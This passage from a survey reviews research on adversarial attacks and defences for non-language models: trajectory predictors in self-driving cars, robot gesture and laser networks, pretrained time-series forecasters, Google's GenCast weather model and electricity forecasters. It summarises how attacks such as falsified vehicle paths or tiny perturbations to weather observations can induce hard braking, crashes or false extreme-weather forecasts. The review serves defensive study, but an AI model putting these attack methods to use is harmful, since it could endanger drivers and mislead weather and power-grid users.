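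The fourth defence, feature squeezing, simplifies the image by reducing its colours or smoothing it, and raises an alarm if this changes the prediction too much. At the best setting, it detected 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images, which is one false alarm per second for a car that processes 20 images per second. Deng and colleagues did not try a known method of evading this defence because the method takes too long to run in a moving car. But an attacker could compute a universal perturbation in advance, so running time may not be an obstacle.

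Attacks computed on one network and used on another succeeded only 4% of the time on average, though one combination reached 30%. Deng and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to keep their networks secret, but Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy.

### Misleading a car about its neighbours

A self-driving car also predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds and plans its own path around them. An attacker who drives near the car along a slightly unusual path can distort these predictions without hacking the car. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for such paths by altering recorded ones. They moved each position by at most 1 metre and kept speed and acceleration within the range of nearly all the recorded driving.

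Across ten combinations of predictors and data sets, the attack raised the average distance between predicted and actual positions by 167%, and the distance at the last predicted moment by 150%. In 62% of attacks, the prediction moved more than half a lane width in the direction the attacker wanted. On one data set, an attack limited to 0.2 metres still raised the average error by 86%.

A car makes a new prediction several times per second, and the attacker's one path has to mislead all of them. When Zhang and colleagues required the attack to last for three seconds, the share of attacks that exceeded half a lane fell from 54% to 22% on the same data set. However, even one bad prediction can be dangerous. In one case, the self-driving car wrongly predicted that a car driving straight beside it was about to change lanes. The planning rules then called for braking at 12 metres per second squared,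 harder than the software's normal limit. The researchers reproduced the attack on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator.

They found that adversarial paths change acceleration unusually often, so they tried smoothing the observed paths. Smoothing every new path lowered the error under attack by 13% but raised the error on clean data by 28%. Smoothing only the paths that a detector flagged as suspicious lowered the error under attack by 12% and raised the clean error by 6%, although the detector also flagged 27% of normal paths. Smoothing paths during both training and use, and adding random perturbations to the training data, worked best. This lowered the error under attack by 26% and raised the clean error by 11%. In the lane-change case, retraining reduced the average sideways error by only 28%, from 1.27 to 0.91 metres, but it halved the braking.

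Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue in *AdvDO* that this kind of attack, which perturbs positions directly, can produce paths that no car could follow. Accelerations calculated from positions recorded twice per second are unreliable, and the highest in one common data set is over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can reach. Their own attack perturbs acceleration and curvature in a physical model of a car. It raised prediction errors by more than 50% on general measures and 37% on measures tied to the car's planning. In a simulator, it caused collisions and drove cars off the road. Adversarial training with this attack improved robustness by 54%.

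### Why random predictions weaken training

Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and may protect against only one of an attacker's possible aims. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, found another problem, caused by the design of the predictors.

A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so many predictors generate several possible futures, each by combining the observed paths with a different random code. This randomness interferes with the attack used in training. If one code produces a left turn and the next a right turn, the gradient may shift the car's observed path in opposite directions at successive steps of the attack. The steps partly cancel out, so the network trains on weak attacks and learns little from them.

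Cao and colleagues replace the random code with the average of its distribution when they compute the attack. The same path then always gives the same prediction, and every gradient step optimizes the same objective. They call this the deterministic attack.

A second problem is that the altered paths keep changing during training, and the network can amplify small changes into large differences in its internal description of the paths. It may then learn to ignore the observed paths and rely on the random code alone. Cao and colleagues showed this with a network that completes a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. After training on adversarial perturbations, it drew the same digit for every quarter they gave it.

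They therefore added two terms to the training loss. If X is the observed paths, Y the actual future and g the network's internal description, the loss is

$$L(X+\delta,\,Y)+L(X,\,Y)+0.1\,\|g(X+\delta)-g(X)\|_2$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second is the loss on clean data, which gives the network a fixed set of examples to learn from while the attacks change. The third keeps the network's internal representation of an altered path close to that of the original.

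Finally, they enlarged the training data with invented paths. They used a physical model of a car to shift recorded vehicles forwards, backwards, left or right, while keeping them in their lanes and discouraging collisions. The added variety reduces overfitting.

The table shows what each step contributed for a small version of AgentFormer, a leading predictor at the time. The error is the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions. The attacker can move each observed position by up to 1 metre.

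| Training | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Adversarial, with random codes | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Adversarial, with the deterministic attack | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Internal description kept stable | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| Clean-data loss added | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| Invented paths added | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Adversarial training with random codes provided 30% of the total reduction in attacked error, and switching to the deterministic attack provided another 63%. The last three steps mainly cut the rise in clean error, from 24% to 3%.

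### Adversarial training compared with smoothing

Cao and colleagues also compared their method with smoothing on the full version of AgentFormer. Each cell gives the errors on clean and attacked inputs, in metres.

| Defence | ε = 0.5 m | ε = 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 / 5.09 | 1.86 / 8.57 |
| Adversarial training with random codes | 2.52 / 3.81 | 2.56 / 6.81 |
| Smoothing every new path | 2.40 / 4.43 | 2.41 / 7.44 |
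| Smoothing only suspicious paths | 2.08 / 4.45 | 2.03 / 7.59 |
| Smoothing in training, plus altered paths | 2.17 / 4.14 | 2.13 / 6.62 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 1.91 / 2.73 | 1.95 / 2.86 |

Their method lowered the attacked error by 46% at 0.5 metres and 67% at 1 metre, and raised the clean error by only 3% and 5%. Its attacked error was 34% and 57% below that of the best smoothing method. (The paper's text gives smaller advantages of 21% and 45%, which do not match its own table.)

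Doubling the radius hardly changed the error with their method, which can be a sign of gradient masking. It is reassuring, though, that the method reduced the error from 3.34 metres to 2.21 under a different attack, Zhang and colleagues' more constrained one at 1 metre. In the same test, adversarial training with random codes raised the error to 3.52 metres, and the two smoothing methods gave 3.29 and 3.44. A search that does not use gradients would be a useful further check. It should be practical, because a path contains few numbers and Zhang and colleagues found such searches about as effective as gradient attacks.

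These errors may also understate the danger. For each vehicle, Cao and colleagues count only the error of the best of five predicted futures. A self-driving car has no way to identify the best one in advance, so it may react to one of the others.

For a closed-loop test, they connected AgentFormer to a planner that steers a simulated car. Attacks of up to 1 metre caused ten collisions with ordinary training, all of which the car avoided with their method. In one of the illustrated scenarios, smoothing did not prevent the crash.

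This is the most direct evidence in favour of adversarial training for driving, but it covers only ten cases. A defence that failed in a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of avoiding all ten collisions. The other vehicles also replayed their recorded paths, whereas real drivers might have braked or swerved. The test counted only collisions under attack, so it does not show whether the small loss of clean accuracy causes accidents in ordinary driving.

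### A robot in ordinary use

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured how much adversarial training worsens a robot's performance in ordinary use. Their physical robot follows a person at a distance of about 1 metre. One network recognises the gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another turns 541 distance readings from a laser scanner into one of seven movement commands. Both networks are classifiers, not regression models, but their errors have physical consequences.

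The researchers trained the gesture network with FGSM at radii of 0, 1 and 2 brightness levels out of 255. They then tested the robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy on validation images | Misread gestures on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

The count covers only errors that wrongly switched the robot on or off. A 5.6-point fall in accuracy had no visible effect on the robot, but the next fall increased the number of errors ninefold, a pattern that accuracy alone would not have predicted.

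The adversarial training worked poorly. At radius 2, the network recognised only 32.5% of its training images under attack, no better than guessing among three gestures. Lechner and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers to avoid overfitting, so most of the network could not adapt to the attacks.

For the laser network, the researchers used a stricter method related to adversarial training. It calculates limits on the network's output, as in the survival models, to guarantee that the robot never drives forward when the scanner detects an object within 20 centimetres. The robot completed all seven navigation scenarios with ordinary training, but five, four and none at three increasingly strict levels of the new method. At the first two levels, it failed only while driving forward, the movement that the guarantee restricts.

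The ordinary network performed best in practice but was the only one without the guarantee. Carefully chosen laser readings could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that adversarial training causes a net loss in performance. But none of the 14 scenarios included an attacker, so the tests measured all the performance lost to the defences and none of their benefit. The conclusion is reasonable for a robot that nobody is likely to attack. For other robots, whether it holds depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do.

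### The re-examination with newer methods

A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models on three tasks to test whether newer methods changed this result. The methods included larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger penalties on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

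The first task was closed-loop regression, in which a network predicted road curvature from camera images and steered a simulated car. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. The researchers trained the networks on summer and winter images at radii from 0 to 8, then made 100 runs in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night). Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. At the larger radii, no network drove safely. The larger convolutional network and the vision transformer coped best with strong adversarial training, but they did not match networks with ordinary training.

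Adversarial training also made driving worse at night and especially in autumn, two conditions missing from the training data. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore did not extend to natural changes in the scene. Ordinary training gave the best driving across all four conditions.

This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' results, but the simulated drives again included no attacker. The training also differed, since Cao and colleagues used clean and altered paths together, while the standard adversarial training in the curvature task used only altered images. Adding a clean-data loss when training the curvature network would show how much of the damage comes from leaving out clean images.

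The second task was gesture recognition, this time with all layers retrained. The table shows clean accuracy on 459 new images, which stood in for use on the robot, and accuracy on validation images under an iterated FGSM attack at radius 8. ResNet50 is the type of network used in 2021, and ViT-Large is a vision transformer with about 13 times as many weights.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
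|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, radius 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, radius 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Same, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The third task repeated the laser-scanner training with wider networks, without running the robot. The wider networks were a few percentage points more accurate, but none with a safety guarantee reached the 80% accuracy that the earlier robot tests had suggested was necessary. Ordinary networks of the same design reached up to 85.7%.

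Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The driving results support that conclusion, but the best gesture network does not. It scored 5 points lower on clean images and 89 points higher under attack than the most accurate ordinary network, which scored 94.1% and 0.8% respectively. Many operators would accept that trade-off. The researchers consider this network's combination of a large transformer and weight perturbation the most promising direction, although they did not test it on the physical robot.

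## Newer attacks and large pretrained forecasters: where tests are missing

The forecasting defences described so far mostly protect models trained on one data set. Many users now apply large forecasters, pretrained by others on data from many fields, to their own series without further training. Recent studies show how to attack such models, but none of those discussed here tests adversarial training as a defence.

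### Six pretrained forecasters under attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained forecasters on eight data sets, including electricity use, solar power, road traffic and births. The models' weights were not changed after pretraining. Each model forecast from the last 128 readings, and the attacker could alter the most recent 25% to 100% of them.

The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps. The black-box attack, SimBA, tries a small change in a random direction, keeps it if the forecast moves further from the original, and otherwise tries the opposite direction. The table gives the increase in error as a multiple of the clean error, from the least to the most affected data set. A value of 1 means the attack doubled the error.

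| Forecaster | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was among the most accurate models on clean data and by far the most vulnerable to PGD. On the electricity data, its clean error was 27% of demand, and PGD added about 27 times that, bringing the error to more than seven times demand. Limiting the output to plausible values would prevent such extreme errors here too.

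The low PGD figures for TimeMoE are misleading. SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight data sets even though it had no access to the model's weights, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. TimeMoE sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this switching disrupts the gradients. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort readings into bins, so PGD has no gradient to follow. An adaptive attack could replace the bins with a smooth approximation, but the study did not include one, so the worst-case damage to these two models may be much greater than measured.

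Of the six models, UniTS withstood SimBA best. The researchers credit its pretraining on several kinds of task, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

Longer inputs made forecasts more accurate but also easier to attack. When the attacker could alter half the readings, extending the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold and increased the number of readings the attacker controlled from 64 to 256. Larger versions of a model also tended to be more vulnerable to PGD, though TimesFM was an exception.

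The size of these perturbations is hard to judge. The study limits each change to ε times the variance of the input, with ε between 0.25 and 1. The standard deviation would be the natural choice because it has the same units as the data. For a series with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the stated rule allows changes of 25 MW even at the smallest ε, unless the researchers standardised the data first.

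Zhang and colleagues tried no defence. They list adversarial training, detection and provable limits as future work.

### False weather from tiny changes

Weather services are preparing to use machine-learning models alongside traditional simulations. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a leading model from Google. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a forecast remains. Its input is a grid of more than five million values describing the whole atmosphere. Weather services build this grid by combining an earlier short-range forecast with data from satellites, ground stations and other sources. The difference between that forecast and the finished grid, called the background error, indicates how uncertain the values are.

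The attacker knew GenCast's weights, which are public, and altered the grid two days before the target time. Across 100 towns and cities, producing a false forecast of extreme heat or wind took noise with a standard deviation about 0.08% as large as that of the background error. For extreme rain, the figure was less than 0.05%. If the background error for temperature had a standard deviation of 1 degree, the typical change would be less than a thousandth of a degree. The paper's abstract describes this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentages refer to the size of the changes, not the share of values altered.

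At 0.25%, the largest noise level tested, the attack raised forecast temperatures by an average of 24.6 degrees Celsius and 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. It could also hide real dangers, removing Cyclone Amphan's heavy rain from the forecast in one test and moving Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans in another.

These tests altered the finished grid, but a real attacker would have to falsify satellite or station readings before the weather service combined them with other data. The attacker would also have to keep falsifying them, because each new forecast uses fresh observations. To allow for the first problem, Imgrund and colleagues limited the noise to well below what they estimate a single satellite could contribute, but they did not run the attack through a real system for combining observations.

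They also tested whether a defender could detect the extra noise. Even a defender who knew the normal noise level exactly would have detected only about 3% of the heat and wind attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. They conclude that statistical detection is not viable. However, their test measured only the amount of noise and ignored its pattern, which revealed the false traffic jams.

Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, consider an attacker who alters a weather model's forecast before other software uses it to plot a cyclone's track. Adversarial training of the weather model can't help in that case, because the model has already produced the forecast.

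### An untested judgement about cost

Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training of such a model to be "likely prohibitively expensive" or to make its forecasts worse. They did not measure either effect and leave the question to future work.

Using the full attack to train GenCast may require too much computation. The attack takes 50 gradient steps, and each step works back through four successive 12-hour forecasts with two noise-removal steps apiece. Altering one example would therefore take roughly 400 passes through the network, whereas ordinary training uses a single noise-removal step, or one pass, per example.

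Training against a one-step attack on a single noise-removal step would only roughly double the computation, but it might give little protection. Two older attacks that used a single noise level failed to fake extreme wind or rain even at 0.25%, so a model trained against such attacks might still fail against the stronger one. Fine-tuning on a small share of altered data, as Anand and Pappas did for electricity forecasts, would be another option to test that needs little computation.

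The closest measurement of the effect on accuracy comes from the German wind power network, which also takes weather maps as input. Adversarial training raised its clean error by 19%. GenCast is far larger and has a different task, so it could lose more or less accuracy. But weather services want GenCast because it is more accurate than the best traditional system, and even a modest loss of accuracy could remove that advantage.

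### One reading, one false value

In a real series, a falsified reading keeps the same false value in every forecast that uses it. Most test attacks alter each forecast's input separately, so the same reading can have different false values in different forecasts.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) presents an attack that gives each reading a single false value. The attack adds up a reading's loss gradients from all the inputs that contain it, then moves the reading in the direction that most increases the total loss. It repeats this ten times and keeps each reading within 10% of its true value.

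On data from electricity transformers, this attack raised the average MSE of four forecasters by 10.9%, from 0.408 to 0.452. The researchers also made older attacks consistent by randomly picking one of the conflicting false values for each reading. PGD then raised the error by 4.6%, and three other standard attacks raised it by 6.1% to 6.4%. Random picking probably weakens these attacks, because it splits up perturbations whose parts were meant to work together.

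The new attack is unrealistic in its own way, because it requires knowledge of the future. The forecasters take 96 hourly readings and predict the next 96. To choose the false value for one hour, the attack uses every input that contains that hour, along with the true values for the 96 hours after each input. The last of those values comes 191 hours after the altered hour, so the attacker would need almost eight days of future data.

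Consistency matters only to an attacker who wants to distort many forecasts in a row. Someone who needs one bad forecast, such as the one that sets tomorrow's electricity purchases, can choose the best perturbation for that input alone. But over a long series of forecasts, adversarial training on contradictory values may reduce accuracy in order to resist attacks that nobody could carry out. None of the four forecasters that Su and colleagues list is adversarially trained, so we can't tell from their results how much this matters.

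### Choosing when to attack

A real attacker also has to act as the data arrive. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, studied an attacker who sees only recent readings and alters them at fewer than 10% of time steps. The attacker targeted a convolutional network that forecast household electricity use one step ahead from minute-by-minute data. A second model predicted a range for each outcome, and the attacker acted when this range was unusually wide compared with recent ones. Many of these time steps fell in periods of peak demand.

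The researchers report that their selective attack increased the error by a factor of up to 2.42 compared with an attack that ignores timing, rather than with clean forecasts. This figure counts only the attacked moments. The advantage was much smaller in some tests, falling to only 8% on one of the two data sets with an iterated FGSM attack at the largest radius.

The perturbations may explain only part of the difference. A wide predicted range normally means that the outcome is hard to forecast, so the network's error was probably higher at those moments even without an attack. (The paper calls them moments of high confidence, which reverses the usual meaning.) The paper's results tables don't give the error without an attack for those moments, so readers can't separate the two effects.

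The selective attack also made a detector less reliable. With iterated FGSM at the smallest radius, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.434 to 0.248 on one data set. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network either. Most experiments on adversarial training average the attacked error over all hours, which could hide a weakness at the evening peak. A better test would let the attacker choose when to attack the defended and undefended models separately, then report clean and attacked errors at those times.

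### Detection and repair around a frozen model

A company that rents a closed forecaster can't retrain it, because it has no access to the weights. Even with an open model, adversarial training may cost too much or protect only against the attacks used in training. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, give these reasons for leaving the forecaster unchanged and checking and correcting its inputs instead. The traffic detector also corrected inputs, but its forecaster had already been adversarially trained.

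Their detector must accept or reject an input before the forecast can be checked against the real outcome, so it hides the later part of the recorded input, has the forecaster predict it from the earlier part, and compares the prediction with the actual readings. Six small models each assess a different kind of evidence, such as the size of the prediction errors or the shape of the forecast. A seventh combines their outputs to accept or reject the input.

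If the detector rejects an input, a repair step separates the slow trend from the faster fluctuations and shrinks the fluctuations. It decides how much to shrink them by searching for a similar stretch of clean data from the same customer. If it finds no close match, the system instead uses a simple forecast that assumes recent demand will continue.

Shi and colleagues tested this on three hourly electricity datasets with two black-box attacks. Their best detector, built around the forecaster TimeLLM, had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00. With TimesFM, the lowest score was 0.78. That is only modestly better than the 0.67 a detector would score by rejecting everything, because half the test cases were attacks.

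Attacks would be much rarer in practice, so false alarms matter more. In one comparison, the best version caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, those rates would produce about 23 false alarms for every attack caught.

The repair brought forecasts closer to those from clean data in every test, reducing the relative squared error by 39% to 89% for TimeLLM and 9% to 45% for TimesFM. A flat line at the clean forecast's average has an error of 1, and the repaired forecasts still had errors above 1 in five of the 12 tests. The 89% reduction, for example, took the error from 10.4 to 1.14. On one data set some errors were in the thousands, probably because the measure divides by almost zero when demand hardly varies.

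The repair worked less well when demand was unusual, as the next table shows. The harm column gives the share of repairs that raised the forecast error by more than 1%.

| Conditions | Reduction in input error | Rejected inputs repaired | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same season | 61.8% | 94.2% | 2.1% |
| Different season | 42.8% | 72.6% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 29.4% | 55.1% | 9.7% |

Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at most, just within the 16-millisecond limit that the researchers took from an industry standard. That limit also has to cover sending the data.

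The main weakness is that Shi and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same two attacks. They report no test with an unfamiliar attack or an adaptive attacker who tries to deceive the detector and the repair step. They also did not compare their system with an adversarially trained forecaster, so it is unclear from the study which protects better.

### No evidence from the field

None of these six studies reports an attack on a learned forecaster in use, or a defence that has stopped one. They rely on recorded data and simulations. Shi and colleagues also tested a tool that searches power-grid logs for signs of intrusion. It found 14 of 18 attacks, but the logs came from a simulator.

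Deng and colleagues mention a 2014 intrusion at the US weather agency NOAA that disrupted satellite data. They also mention a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at a Paris airport, after unusual readings coincided with profitable bets on the weather. Both incidents suggest that weather data are a realistic target, but the paper describes neither as an attempt to mislead a machine-learning model with calculated perturbations.

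This gap makes it hard to decide whether a defence is worth using. In the wind and mobile-phone experiments, adversarial training lowered the average error only when attacks were frequent enough, but none of these six studies measures how often real attacks occur.
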